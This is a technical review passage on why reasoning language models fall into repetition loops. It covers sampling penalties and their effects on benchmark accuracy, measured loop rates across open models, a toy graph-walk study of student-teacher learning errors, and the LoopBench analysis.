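Reports from users of reasoning models are anecdotal, but they are consistent with this evidence. Unsloth, a company that publishes modified versions of open models, notes in its guide *QwQ-32B* that people had encountered "infinite generations" and many repetitions with QwQ-32B. Unsloth attributed some of these problems to the software that runs the model.

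Qwen warns that the default settings of Ollama, a popular program for running models on a personal computer, are poorly suited to Qwen3. The model can see only 2,048 tokens at a time but can write without limit, because the program drops the oldest text to make room for new text. A reasoning trace of ordinary length would soon push out the user's question. A loop would have no token limit to end it, and dropping old text would do little to stop it, because the most recent copies of the repeated passage stay in view. Qwen advises users to set both limits themselves, and its example commands for a similar program allow 40,960 tokens of context and 32,768 tokens of output.

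### How the penalties work

A sampling penalty lowers the scores of tokens that the text already contains, before the software computes the probabilities. Let *cᵢ* be the number of times token *i* has appeared so far. The three common penalties replace the score *zᵢ* as follows:

> Presence penalty: zᵢ − α if cᵢ > 0
>
> Frequency penalty: zᵢ − β·cᵢ
>
> Repetition penalty: zᵢ / θ if cᵢ > 0 and zᵢ > 0, or zᵢ·θ if cᵢ > 0 and zᵢ < 0

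A token that has not appeared keeps its score. The presence and frequency penalties are off when α and β are 0, and the repetition penalty is off when θ is 1.

In the example, a presence penalty of 1.5 lowers the looping token's score from 8 to 6.5. If the rival has not appeared yet, its score stays at 5, and the odds at a temperature of 1 fall from about 20 to 1 to about 4.5 to 1. The looping token's probability is then about 82 per cent, so top-p no longer discards the rival. But if the rival has appeared even once, its score drops to 3.5, so the difference is 3 again and the odds return to about 20 to 1.

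In a long trace, the words most likely to lead out of a loop, such as "So" or "Therefore", will usually have appeared within the first few thousand tokens. From then on, the presence penalty lowers the scores of nearly all plausible candidates by the same amount, so it barely changes their relative odds. The penalty also stays the same size however long the loop runs. If self-reinforcement widens the gap between the looping token's score and a rival's from 3 to 10, a penalty of 1.5 still leaves odds of nearly 5,000 to 1 in favour of the loop, even if the rival has never appeared and so isn't penalised.

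A presence penalty favors tokens the model has not yet used. In an English trace these include most Chinese words, which probably explains Qwen's warning about language mixing. Suppose an English word already in the trace scores 8 and its unused Chinese equivalent scores 6.8. A presence penalty of 1.5 lowers the English word's score to 6.5, making the Chinese word more likely. The token that closes the reasoning trace is also unused, so its odds relative to any used token rise by a factor of e^1.5, or about 4.5. The penalty might therefore stop a loop by ending the trace instead of redirecting it, and it would do the same to a trace that was making progress.

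The frequency penalty does keep growing. With β at 0.1, a looping token that has appeared 40 more times than its rival loses 4 points relative to it, so in the example the rival now leads by 1 point. Each cycle of a verbatim loop lowers the scores of the tokens in the loop relative to all others, so the loop must eventually break. But the penalty also applies to useful tokens. An equals sign that has appeared 100 times in a long derivation has lost 10 points, even if every use was correct.

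The repetition penalty is harder to reason about because it scales scores instead of subtracting from them. With θ at 1.3, the looping token's score falls from 8 to about 6.2, and its odds against an unused rival fall to about 3 to 1. If both tokens have appeared, the rival's score falls to about 3.8 and the odds are 10 to 1. Unlike the presence penalty, then, the repetition penalty still changes the odds between two used tokens. When both scores are positive, dividing them by θ is the same as raising the temperature by that factor for those tokens only.

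The penalty's strength also depends on the overall level of the scores, which otherwise has no effect on the output. If the model added 10 to every score, the probabilities would stay the same, because they depend only on the differences between scores. But a repetition penalty of 1.3 would now cut the looping token from 18 to about 13.8, while a rival token that had not yet appeared would stay at 15 and take the lead. The same value of θ can therefore have a much stronger effect on one model than on another.

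All of these rules adjust the token scores after the model has computed them. The attention heads that copy earlier text keep copying, so the penalty has to outweigh them again at each token. Ending a loop with a penalty therefore doesn't show which circuit was sustaining it. A penalty based on token counts also can't detect a semantic loop, and at most makes the model restate the same doubt in different words.

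### What penalties do to accuracy

Xie and colleagues compared the three penalties at a temperature of 0.6 on four benchmarks. GSM8K and MATH-500 are the school and competition problems described earlier. AIME25 has 30 problems from a selective American mathematics contest, and GPQA-Diamond has 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The scores without a penalty match those of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the models distilled from R1. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

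| Setting | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME25 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 89.76 | 90.80 | 37.92 | 43.43 |
| Presence penalty | 89.61 | 89.80 | 41.67 | 48.48 |
| Repetition penalty | 86.05 | 87.20 | 25.83 | 49.49 |
| Frequency penalty | 78.54 | 43.80 | 13.33 | 36.87 |

The frequency penalty grows with every use of a token, so it should do more damage in longer traces, and on the three mathematics benchmarks it did. Without a penalty, the model wrote an average of 565 tokens on GSM8K, 3,597 on MATH-500 and 15,305 on AIME25. With the frequency penalty, it lost about an eighth of its correct answers on GSM8K, more than half on MATH-500 and nearly two thirds on AIME25. On GPQA-Diamond, however, it lost only about 15 per cent of its correct answers, even though its traces averaged 6,201 tokens. This may be partly because guessing among four options already gives a score of 25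 per cent. Science questions may also depend less on writing the same digits and symbols hundreds of times.

Accuracy scores can't show how the traces went wrong. The model may have written wrong digits because the penalty had made the correct ones too unlikely, or it may have ended its reasoning early because the closing token was one of the few without a penalty. The penalty formula could produce either error.

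Xie and colleagues conclude that penalties interfere too much with reasoning and are "too volatile to be usable". This fits the frequency penalty. It also fits the repetition penalty, which lowered the AIME25 score by 12 points and raised the GPQA-Diamond score by 6. But it doesn't fit the presence penalty well, the one Qwen recommends, which lowered scores by 1 point or less on the two easier benchmarks and raised them by about 4 and 5 points on the harder ones.

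The gains are too small to rely on. On GPQA-Diamond, 5 points is ten questions out of 198, and a second run at the same temperature could easily differ by that much. But the table shows no sign of serious harm. If the penalty stopped some traces from looping until the output limit, we would expect a gain on hard questions, but the test measured accuracy, not looping, so this explanation is a guess. The presence penalty may also have done little harm because it had little effect after the first few thousand tokens.

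### Side effects in code

Code, like mathematics, depends on exact repetition. A program has to use the same names and commands every time, and a synonym is an error. Lazaridis and colleagues found that a repetition penalty of at least 1.15 reduced loops in several cases with Gemma 4. They then asked the E4B model to write a program in Rust with the penalty at 1.30. In 22 of 30 attempts, the model wrote until it reached the maximum length, and its syntax got steadily worse.

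The penalty pushed correct tokens that had already appeared below similar ones that had not. After several uses of `writeln!`, the Rust command that prints a line of text, the model switched to `writable!`, which does not exist. In refusals, "I cannot help with that" became "I cannot help with thus". In most attempts, the model also used up its entire output limit without producing a working program, which the penalty was supposed to prevent.

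With a repetition penalty of 1.15, the Rust code was as good as with no penalty. The largest Gemma 4 model, with 31 billion parameters, wrote normal Rust even at 1.30. Lazaridis and colleagues expect it to fail in the same way on other prompts where the correct token has a smaller lead over the alternatives. The repetition penalty also depends on the general level of a model's scores, so the effective penalty may have differed between the two models. The evidence on code comes from a single prompt, so the threshold between 1.15 and 1.30 is specific to that task and that model.

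A more selective penalty has run into similar trouble. DRY, short for "don't repeat yourself", lowers a token's score only if the token would extend a sequence that has already occurred. In llama.cpp, another program for running models on personal computers, the reduction is

> m · b^(n − a)

where *n* is the length of the matching sequence, *a* is the length that goes unpunished, and *m* and *b* set the strength. With *m* at 0.8 and the usual values of 1.75 for *b* and 2 for *a*, a token that would extend a match of seven tokens loses about 13 points. That is enough to break most verbatim loops within a cycle or two, and it leaves an equals sign alone unless the text before it is also a repeat. Even so, when Unsloth tried a DRY penalty of 0.8 on QwQ-32B, it caused syntax errors, especially in code. Programs repeat whole sequences as a matter of course, and DRY has no means of telling a loop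 from the fifth correct call to the same function.

The order in which the software applies its rules matters as well, so two users with identical penalty values can get different results from the same model. Unsloth reported that anyone using a repetition penalty with QwQ-32B in llama.cpp also had to rearrange the other sampling steps, or the model would generate endlessly. In the example of the two tokens, if top-p comes first and leaves only the looping token, a later penalty has no effect because the software has no other token to pick. If the penalty comes first, the rival token survives the top-p cut. This example doesn't explain Unsloth's fix, which moves DRY from before top-p to after it and should therefore weaken DRY inside a confident loop.

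## Loops in contest mathematics and in a toy graph task

Sampling settings can get a model out of a loop, but they don't explain why its probabilities favoured the loop. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) argue that a student model learns its teacher's reasoning imperfectly during training, and that the resulting errors make it more likely to return to earlier steps than to take the next one. They counted loops in nine open-weight reasoning models on contest mathematics, then reproduced looping in small Transformers that they trained to find paths through a graph.

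The paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Its October 2026 version corrects an error in the graph experiments. They had mishandled padding, the filler tokens that bring training sequences to the same length. The error did not affect the counts for real models. Some of the corrected graph results are weaker than the originals, but they are in the same direction.

### Which models loop, and on which problems

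Each model answered each of the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests 20 times at each temperature, with a limit of 30,000 tokens and no repetition penalty. A response counted as a loop if it contained the same 30-token string at least 20 times. Greedy responses to the same problem vary only because rounding differences in the hardware can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, so 20 of them are much less informative than 20 independent trials.

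The definition is strict. A loop of the seven-token sentence from the pen example would meet it after about 160 tokens, while a loop of a 300-token paragraph would need nearly 6,000. Pipis and colleagues also tried a looser rule, ten occurrences of a ten-token string. The measured rate for QwQ-32B rose from 4 to 49 per cent, but nearly all the responses they inspected that only the looser rule had flagged were false alarms, such as an algebraic expression reused legitimately. The strict counts are therefore reliable for verbatim loops but miss most semantic ones.

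The table shows the share of responses that loop at temperature 0. OpenThinker3 is a family of open models trained on traces from QwQ-32B, and Phi-4 is a family of models from Microsoft.

| Model | Teacher | Looping (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1 | 76 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1 | 49 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | R1 | 37 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1 | 54 |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | QwQ-32B | 30 |
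| OpenThinker3-7B | QwQ-32B | 10 |
| QwQ-32B | – | 4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | o3-mini | 43 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | o3-mini | 45 |

Larger models looped less within the Qwen and OpenThinker3 families. The smaller OpenThinker3 student looped in 30 per cent of responses, compared with 4 per cent for its teacher. Pipis and colleagues take this gap as a sign that something goes wrong in learning. But the student is also about twenty times smaller than its teacher, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of distillation from that of size.

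The 32-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model is a better comparison because it is the same size as QwQ-32B and still looped in 37 per cent of responses. It also looped more often than the smallest OpenThinker3 model. Size alone can't account for that, so training must matter a good deal. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning errors, because the two models also learned from different data.

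Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026) independently found the same ordering by size in *When Does In-Context Search Help?* They looked only at failed traces on AIME 2025 and counted a loop whenever a model kept resuming from a line of argument it had already rejected, which is closer to a semantic loop. With greedy decoding, loops appeared in 83 per cent of failures for the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model, 52 per cent for the 7-billion model and 44 per cent for the 14-billion model. Nucleus sampling lowered these figures to 48, 38 and 28 per cent. However, *Circular Reasoning* reports a conflicting result on model size from its own benchmark.

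Harder problems produced more loops. For each model, Pipis and colleagues picked the five problems it solved most often at a temperature of 0.8 and the five it solved least often, then counted loops at temperature 0. They report looping in 51 per cent of responses to the hard problems and 13 per cent of responses to the easy ones. Ranking the problems at a different temperature helps separate difficulty from looping, because a model that loops on a problem will also fail it. It does so only partly, since some looping remains at 0.8.

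Phi-4, by contrast, looped more on easy problems. It often found the answer, presented it, and then endlessly repeated sentences like "We'll produce answer in plain text". It reached this point more often on problems it could solve. These loops fit the theory badly, because the model had finished the mathematics and only had to stop.

### Instruct models and reinforcement learning

Instruct models, which developers tune to answer directly without a long reasoning trace, mostly looped less than reasoning models. Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct hardly looped at all, even though Pipis and colleagues required only ten repeats to count a loop in an instruct model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct did loop, but less than the reasoning models of the same families. The output limit was 3,000 tokens for the Qwen mathematics model and 14,000 for Phi-4, but 30,000 for the two that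 looped. Short answers also give loops fewer chances to start, so length may partly explain the difference.

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) compares Qwen3-0.6B with thinking on and off, using the same weights. In thinking mode, tested on the first 18 problems of GSM8K, the model became repetitive at low temperature. Its traces kept returning close to earlier passages, but none ended in an exact loop. With thinking off, it never looped on the first 20 problems. The sample is tiny and the thinking traces were longer, so length is again a possible cause.

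A light round of reinforcement learning did not reduce loops in Phi-4-reasoning, even though a trace that never reaches an answer earns no reward for one. The loop rate was 43 per cent before this training and 45 per cent in the resulting model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Other developers have had much better results when they trained specifically against loops. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* reports that the company's small reasoning model looped on 14.98 per cent of test prompts after imitation training. Preference training that used looping responses as examples to avoid reduced this to 4.32 per cent, and reinforcement learning with a penalty on repeated strings reduced it to 0.36 per cent.

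The type of reward also affects looping. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-8B looped in 56.8 per cent of AIME 2025 responses before reinforcement learning, 48.1 per cent after training with one rubric-based reward and 26.5 per cent after training with a step-wise version. The paper defines loops broadly, including any response with more than 20 self-correction phrases. The first reward raised the average number of these phrases from 0.9 to 25.4, so it seems to have replaced one kind of looping with another.

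### Handing the student's text to the teacher

Pipis and colleagues examined two greedy traces from OpenThinker3-1.5B to see what happens where a loop begins. In one problem, the letters A to L are grouped at random into six pairs, each pair is written as a two-letter word in alphabetical order, and the words are sorted. The task is to find the probability that the last word contains G. The model counted the possible pairings correctly. It then explained several times, in different words, that the letters of each word are in alphabetical order, moved on to restating the question, and came back to the letters. By the end, it was writing "the word is the two letters in order" over and over, so the semantic loop had become a verbatim one. It never reached the useful insight that, if the last word contains G, no pair can consist of two letters from H to L.

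The other problem asks how many eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once are divisible by 22. The model correctly worked out that the digits in the even positions must sum to 18. It then set the last digit aside but still required the other three even positions to sum to 18, which would make the last digit 0, a contradiction. It went back to the divisibility rule, derived the same condition, and reached the same contradiction five more times. It finally switched to another wrong equation and began listing sets of three digits that sum to 17. It found all three sets but kept rechecking them until it reached the output limit.

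Pipis and colleagues cut these traces at three points and let both the student and its teacher, QwQ-32B, continue from the same text. From the start of the final loop in the letter problem, using greedy decoding, all five student continuations looped and none of the teacher's did, although the teacher did not always get the right answer. From the contradiction in the digit problem, the teacher corrected the mistake immediately in all five attempts. The student repeated the loop two or three more times, got out of it, and later got stuck in the list of digits.

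They also drew 50 random continuations from each model and had OpenAI's GPT-5 judge how many made progress. A continuation made progress if it stated a key insight in the letter problem, fixed the equation at the contradiction, or finished the count in the list of digits.

| Where the text was cut | Student, temp. 0.7 | Teacher, temp. 0.7 | Student, temp. 1 | Teacher, temp. 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
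| Letter problem, start of the final loop | 1 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| Digit problem, first contradiction | 19 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Digit problem, inside the final loop | 10 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 42 of 50 |

At every point, the teacher was more likely than the student to make progress, which supports the idea that the student had failed to learn something the teacher could do. However, with greedy decoding from inside the final loop, all five of the teacher's continuations also got stuck. Pipis and colleagues suggest that the confused text before the cut may have caused the teacher to loop, or that the teacher has learning errors of its own.

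A larger experiment supports the first suggestion. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatch Matters*, studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes the text and a teacher model scores every token. They took looping responses from a student, cut each one 200 tokens after the repetition began, and had the teacher, Qwen3-8B, continue with greedy decoding. In 93 per cent of cases, at least four fifths of the eight-token strings in the teacher's continuation had already appeared in the last part of the student's text. The more copies the text contained, the more confidently the teacher predicted another. The training signal therefore weakens where the student needs correcting, and the share of repetitive responses rose from 16.8 to 48.4 per cent during training.

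A better-trained model can often make progress if the trace is cut before the repetition starts, but if the cut comes 200 tokens into a loop, the model usually copies the loop. This suggests that learning errors help start loops, while something also present in stronger models keeps them going.

### Why a student may prefer the easy step

The main cause that Pipis and colleagues propose is what they call risk aversion. At a given point in a proof, the teacher usually takes a step forward but sometimes restates or rechecks something earlier. Restating is easy for the student to imitate because the text is already there, whereas the step forward depends on details of the problem that the student may be unable to tell apart.

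Proposition 3.1 in the paper makes this exact. Take *n* kinds of situation, all equally common in the training data. In situation *i*, the teacher takes the hard step *aᵢ* with probability 1 − *p* and the easy step *a₀*, which is the same everywhere, with probability *p*. A student that cannot distinguish the situations must use one set of probabilities *q* for all of them. Its average training loss is

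> −p log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) Σᵢ log qᵢ

Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the loss is smallest when each one equals its weight in this formula:

> q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n

With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 5, the teacher goes forward with probability 0.7. The student splits that probability equally among five candidates, so each gets 0.14, while the easy step of going back keeps its 0.30. A greedy student therefore always goes back, even though a greedy teacher would always go forward. If going back returns the student to the same choice, it loops.

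The easy step is the most likely one whenever *n* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*. At *p* = 0.3, three indistinguishable candidates are enough, but if the teacher goes back only one time in twenty, 20 are needed. Pipis and colleagues use this to explain the behavior of the instruct models, whose training texts contain fewer restatements and restarts. They argue that reinforcement learning can produce the same effect, because it is roughly equivalent to training a model on the best of its several attempts, which it may not be able to imitate.

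Applying the proposition to language takes an extra assumption, because a step in a proof is many tokens long and greedy decoding compares single tokens. If all five hard steps began with "So" and the restatement began with "Wait", then "So" would have a probability of 0.7 and greedy decoding would pick it. The model would then take a step forward, perhaps a wrong one. The argument therefore works best when the candidate steps begin with different tokens.

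### The star graph

In the graph task, a start node leads to a root, and several arms lead out from the root. One arm ends at the goal. The main version has five arms, each with four nodes beyond the root. The model receives the start, the goal and a shuffled list of connections, and has to write a walk from the start to the goal. At every node, the training walks move towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3.

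Nearly every move is easy, because the nodes along an arm have only one way forward. But at the root, the model must work out which arm ends at the goal before it has entered any of them. Bachmann and Nagarajan had earlier shown that Transformers trained to predict the next token fail to learn this choice. The root is therefore a real case of *n* = 5 with *p* = 0.3.

Pipis and colleagues trained a 12-layer Transformer with about 85 million parameters on two million such sequences. At low temperature, the model went back and forth between the start and the root, as predicted. At a temperature of 0.2, it returned from the root to the start an average of 6.16 times per walk and reached the goal in 19.83 per cent of walks, about the same as guessing among five arms.

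A student with exactly the proposition's probabilities and no memory of its earlier moves would have returned about nine times. The Transformer can use the whole walk so far, and its probability of returning generally fell from one visit to the next. In this version, the history of the loop therefore helped the model leave it, which is the opposite of self-reinforcement.

Results from before the correction indicate that looping depends on how hard the choice is. With shorter arms, the 12-layer model learned the right choice and looped only briefly. Pipis and colleagues also compared models of different sizes on this easier task, using a larger set of node labels. At temperature 0, the 12-layer model returned to the start about 5 times, a 2-layer model about 11 times and a 1-layer model about 72 times. A choice that a larger model can learn can apparently be hard for a smaller one, which would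 explain why small reasoning models loop more.

### Making the same mistake again

Loops also appeared when no step was hard. In another version of the task, the training walk picks one of the five arms at random on every visit to the root, follows it to the end, and returns to the start if the goal isn't there. A perfect learner would give each arm a 20 per cent probability. The trained model came close, but its small errors persisted over time. Pipis and colleagues call these temporally correlated errors.

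They compared each visit to the root with the next one. The same arm had the highest probability both times in 80.46 per cent of these pairs, and the same arm came second both times in 60.29 per cent. With five equally good arms and unrelated errors, both figures would be about 20 per cent. Before the correction, the figures were 96.7 and 76.7 per cent, so the padding error had exaggerated the effect but had not created it.

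Greedy decoding always picks the most probable option, however small its lead. If one arm has a probability of 21 per cent and the others have slightly less than 20, the model takes that arm on every visit for as long as it stays ahead, even if that arm has already led to the wrong place. The digit problem looks similar, since the model kept returning to the same wrong condition.

Pipis and colleagues then changed the training walks to discourage second visits. They lowered the probability of every arm already tried by a fixed margin and shared the difference among the untried ones. With a margin of 0.05, an arm that has failed drops to 15 per cent, and the other four rise to 21.25 per cent each. A perfect greedy student would then try every arm at most once. In the results from before the correction, the margin shortened the walks and made accuracy nearly perfect. The share of visits with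 the same top arm fell from 96.7 to 77.1 per cent, and to 61.6 per cent with a margin of 0.1. This share would be zero for a perfect student, so the model still gave too much probability to arms it had tried. Even so, the result suggests that training students on traces that try something new after a failure could reduce looping.

The two causes can also combine. In a version with ten arms, the teacher takes the correct arm half the time and each of four wrong arms 12.5 per cent of the time. After its first failure, a student that can't otherwise tell the arms apart can recognise the arm it just tried as one of the wrong arms the teacher uses. Its best estimate of the probability that the teacher takes that arm next is therefore 12.5 per cent. The other nine arms share the remaining 87.5 per cent, about 9.7 per cent each, so the arm that just failed is now the most probable single choice.

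With greedy decoding, the trained model visited its most-visited arm an average of 16.89 times per walk, whereas a perfect learner would have gone straight to the goal. It reached the goal in only 15.0 per cent of walks, compared with 79.8 per cent at a temperature of 1. A model can therefore repeat a mistake even though its teacher strongly preferred the right step.

### A few looping texts in the training data

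Neither cause requires each repetition to make the next more likely. In the main graph task, when the training walks included some wrong turns, the probability of going back to the start stayed near 0.3 however often the model had already gone back. In both of the real traces described above, however, the probability of the most likely token climbed towards 100 per cent once the final loop had begun. Researchers had measured the same self-reinforcement in older models.

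Pipis and colleagues produced this climb by replacing 0.1 per cent of the training walks with walks that only go back and forth between the start and the root. The probability of going back then rose towards 1 as a loop continued. They describe this effect as a catalyst, because it strengthens a loop that something else has started. In the version without wrong turns, at a temperature of 0.2, the average number of returns rose from 6.16 to 33.52, and accuracy fell from 19.83 to 9.95 per cent.

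So few examples suffice because ordinary walks rarely repeat the same round many times. An ordinary training walk goes from the start to the root and straight back with probability 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. Five such rounds in a row have a probability of about 0.0004, which is less than the 0.001 share of looping walks. After five rounds, a model that has learned its training data well should therefore give a looping walk the higher probability and predict another round. In this experiment, the growing confidence is a correct inference from the data, unlike the learning errors that start the loop.

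For temporally correlated errors, the climb in confidence appeared with 0.1 per cent of looping walks in the uncorrected experiments, but required 1 per cent in the corrected ones. With that share, the average probability of the most visited arm rose from 20.9 per cent on the first visit to 79.7 per cent on the tenth. Overall looping increased only slightly, because random sampling often broke the sequence of visits before confidence could build up.

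The experiment shows that rare looping texts can cause self-reinforcement, but it doesn't show that they do so in language models. Pipis and colleagues suggest that pretraining data may contain some passages repeated many times. But the model that Xu, Liu and colleagues tested had seen almost no back-to-back repeats in training, so self-reinforcement may not require long loops in the data.

### Why temperature only partly helps

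In the graph task, raising the temperature gets the student away from the root sooner but doesn't help it choose the right arm. With the probabilities from the proposition, a student at the root goes back 30 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, 48 per cent at 0.5 and 90 per cent at 0.2. At any temperature, only one departure in five is down the right arm, because the student can't distinguish the five arms.

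This makes the walks long even when they don't get stuck. If the training walks sometimes take a wrong arm and return to the start, so that the model learns to recover, the rules of the task imply that a perfect learner at a temperature of 1 reaches the goal in about 24 steps on average, and a student that guesses at the root in about 86. Before the correction, Pipis and colleagues measured an average length of 105.5 steps for their trained model and 24.8 for a perfect learner. When the only errors were small and temporally correlated, the lengths were 44.7 and 27.7. They conclude that temperature is a reasonable remedy for small learning errors and a stopgap for large ones.

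In *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (July 2026), Liquid AI located the first token of the first repeat in about 20,000 looping responses and trained models to prefer other plausible tokens at that position. Loops fell from 10.2 to 1.4 per cent of responses in an early version of its LFM2.5-2.6B model, and from 22.9 to 1 per cent in Qwen3.5-4B with greedy decoding. *Jais 3* (2026) applies the same kind of training to a family of Arabic-centric models in six sizes, from 0.9 to 375 billion parameters.

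Before this training, LFM2.5-2.6B scored better on benchmarks at higher temperatures, where it looped less. Afterwards, both models scored best close to greedy decoding and worse near a temperature of 1. Higher temperatures had apparently helped these models by reducing loops, while the randomness otherwise lowered their scores.

The models' scores rose even though the training taught them no new mathematics, so the productive step must often have been available already, with a slightly lower probability than the repeat. This fits the explanation that the hard step is diluted. Liquid AI also found that other tokens could start new loops after one round of training, and that another round sometimes helped. New loops would make sense if the model still lacked a confident next step and produced whichever easy continuation was left.

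### From the graph to real models

Most of the evidence for learning errors as a cause comes from the graph task, where the right probabilities are known. In real traces, Pipis and colleagues could not list all the steps a model might take or measure the probability of each, because the same step can be worded in many ways. They acknowledge this and say that several causes may act at once. Their close examination of student and teacher uses two traces from one small model, with another language model as the judge.

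The proposition predicts that the student goes back about as often as the teacher does, and that its missing probability is spread over other steps forward, most of them wrong. This could be tested more directly. In the letter problem, 42 of the student's 50 continuations at a temperature of 1 contained no key insight, but the count doesn't show what they did instead. If most of them tried new but mistaken ideas, they would support the proposition. If most kept restating the problem, the student would have learned to go back too often, which is a different error.

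The study also measured only text and output probabilities, not hidden states or attention, so it can't show whether induction heads or repetition neurons sustain the loops in the reasoning models or in the graph Transformers. The graph Transformers would be convenient for testing this because they are small and the correct probability of every move is known.

The proposition applies to any model, whether or not it was trained to reason, that learns by predicting text and has an easy way to repeat itself. This includes GPT-2 when it can't continue a sentence well. Reasoning training may make such repetition more common without adding a new mechanism, because it supplies difficult steps and many examples of going back.

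## Hidden states and attention during loops on LoopBench

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues examined what happens inside reasoning models as they enter a loop and stay in it. They argue that these loops differ from ordinary text degeneration because the text a model has written serves as a logical premise for writing the same text again. In the pen example, the sentence "But the question sets no limit" would bring back the doubt it was meant to settle, and the doubt would lead back to the sentence. Ordinary loops don't need this logic, since repeating even a sentence of random tokens makes a model more likely to repeat it again.

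### Seven tasks and two kinds of loop

To produce enough loops to study, Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems unrelated to LoopGuard's test set of the same name. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote 100 problems for each of seven tasks. Three are arithmetic: square roots digit by digit, long division, and roots by Newton's method, all to hundreds of decimal places. The other four require the model to keep track of many steps or conditions:

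- the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between rods
- truth-teller puzzles, in which people make claims about who is lying
- shortest paths through grids with obstacles
- "logical paradoxes", in which perfectly rational agents work out hidden numbers over dozens of rounds

Each LoopBench prompt includes an instruction to be meticulous and to work "without skipping any steps". For a division to 350 decimal places, the model has to write 350 remainders. A Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves, although the model may also answer with a description of the pattern. Few users ask for tasks like these, so the loop rates are weak evidence about everyday use. The model that looped most often on LoopBench did so in 62 per cent of its responses, but in only 7.5 per cent of its responses to 200 graduate-level questions from the SuperGPQA benchmark.

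A response contains a numerical loop if a block of digits repeats for more than 500 tokens in total, and a statement loop if the same sentence or run of sentences recurs more than a set number of times. Both are verbatim loops, so a semantic loop doesn't count until its wording repeats.

Duan and colleagues chose the 500-token threshold because no problem was supposed to need more than 500 digits. But one of their sample problems requires 700 decimal places of the square root of 99,980,001, which is exactly 9,999. The correct answer has 700 zeros after the decimal point, and it counts as a loop if the model uses one token per digit, as the Qwen models do.

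Other numerical loops are real failures. When asked to divide 1 by 193, gpt-oss-20B correctly found that the remainder returns to 1 after 192 steps, which means the decimals repeat every 192 digits. It then wrote a wrong block of about 25 digits over and over.

### Which models loop

The table shows the percentage of LoopBench responses that looped at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9, sampling from only the 15 most likely tokens at each step. Base models have had no training after pretraining.

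| Model | Type | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 17.14 | 44.86 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Reasoning | 19.14 | 37.14 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reasoning | 14.00 | 36.00 |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning | 24.29 | 5.77 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Reasoning | 27.81 | 13.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 18.86 | 10.43 |
| Qwen3-14B | Reasoning | 21.99 | 5.43 |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning | 26.43 | 4.29 |
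| Qwen3-8B-Base | Base | 20.57 | 1.71 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Base | 20.57 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruct | 17.91 | 2.86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Instruct | 19.04 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Instruct | 24.76 | 0.57 |

Numerical loops were about as common in base and instruct models as in reasoning models. Statement loops stayed below 3 per cent in every base and instruct model, but ranged from 4.29 to 44.86 per cent in the reasoning models. The two Qwen3 pairs are the most informative comparison, because each reasoning model was trained from the base model of the same size. In the 8-billion-parameter pair, this training barely changed the rate of numerical loops but raised the rate of statement loops from 1.71 to 10.43 per cent. However, the training covered more than reasoning, and reasoning models also write longer responses.

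Duan and colleagues also tested six models through their developers' online services, with thinking on and off, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025. Statement loops were rare in all six models but more common with thinking on. Gemini and Claude each had them in two of 700 responses with thinking on and in none with it off. Numerical loops were less common with thinking on in five of the six models.

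The contrast between model types is weaker at other temperatures. At a temperature of 0.1, statement loops appeared in 7.43 per cent of responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 8.28 per cent from the base model Gemma-2-27B, compared with 7 to 10 per cent for the three Qwen3 models. The rate for the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 61.43 per cent at 0.1 to 3.86 per cent at 1.0, while the rate for Gemma-2-27B was still 6 per cent at 1.0. Ordinary models can therefore produce statement loops too, and the models distilled from R1 stand out mainly because they do so much more often at low and medium temperatures.

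Numerical loops were harder to remove by raising the temperature. In the same distilled model, they fell only from 30.64 to 14.86 per cent, and in Phi-4-reasoning they rose from 19.71 to 38.86 per cent. All runs with open-weight models used a repetition penalty of 1.1, which would not have helped much once an expansion contained all ten digits.

### The dispute over model size

Duan and colleagues report no significant correlation between looping and model size. On AIME problems, Pipis and colleagues found that larger models in a family looped less, and Wolf and colleagues found the same with a more semantic definition of a loop.

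The LoopBench figures agree with the AIME results better than that summary suggests. Statement loops became rarer with size among both the distilled Qwen models and the Qwen3 models, but numerical loops in Qwen3 became more common, rising from 18.86 to 26.43 per cent. Together, the two kinds total 29, 27 and 31 per cent for the three sizes, so the combined rate does not fall steadily with size. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so models have few occasions to produce endless decimals when solving AIME problems.

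Comparing models across families also hides the effect of size. Statement loops were far rarer in QwQ-32B than in the distilled Qwen model of the same size, as were loops on AIME.

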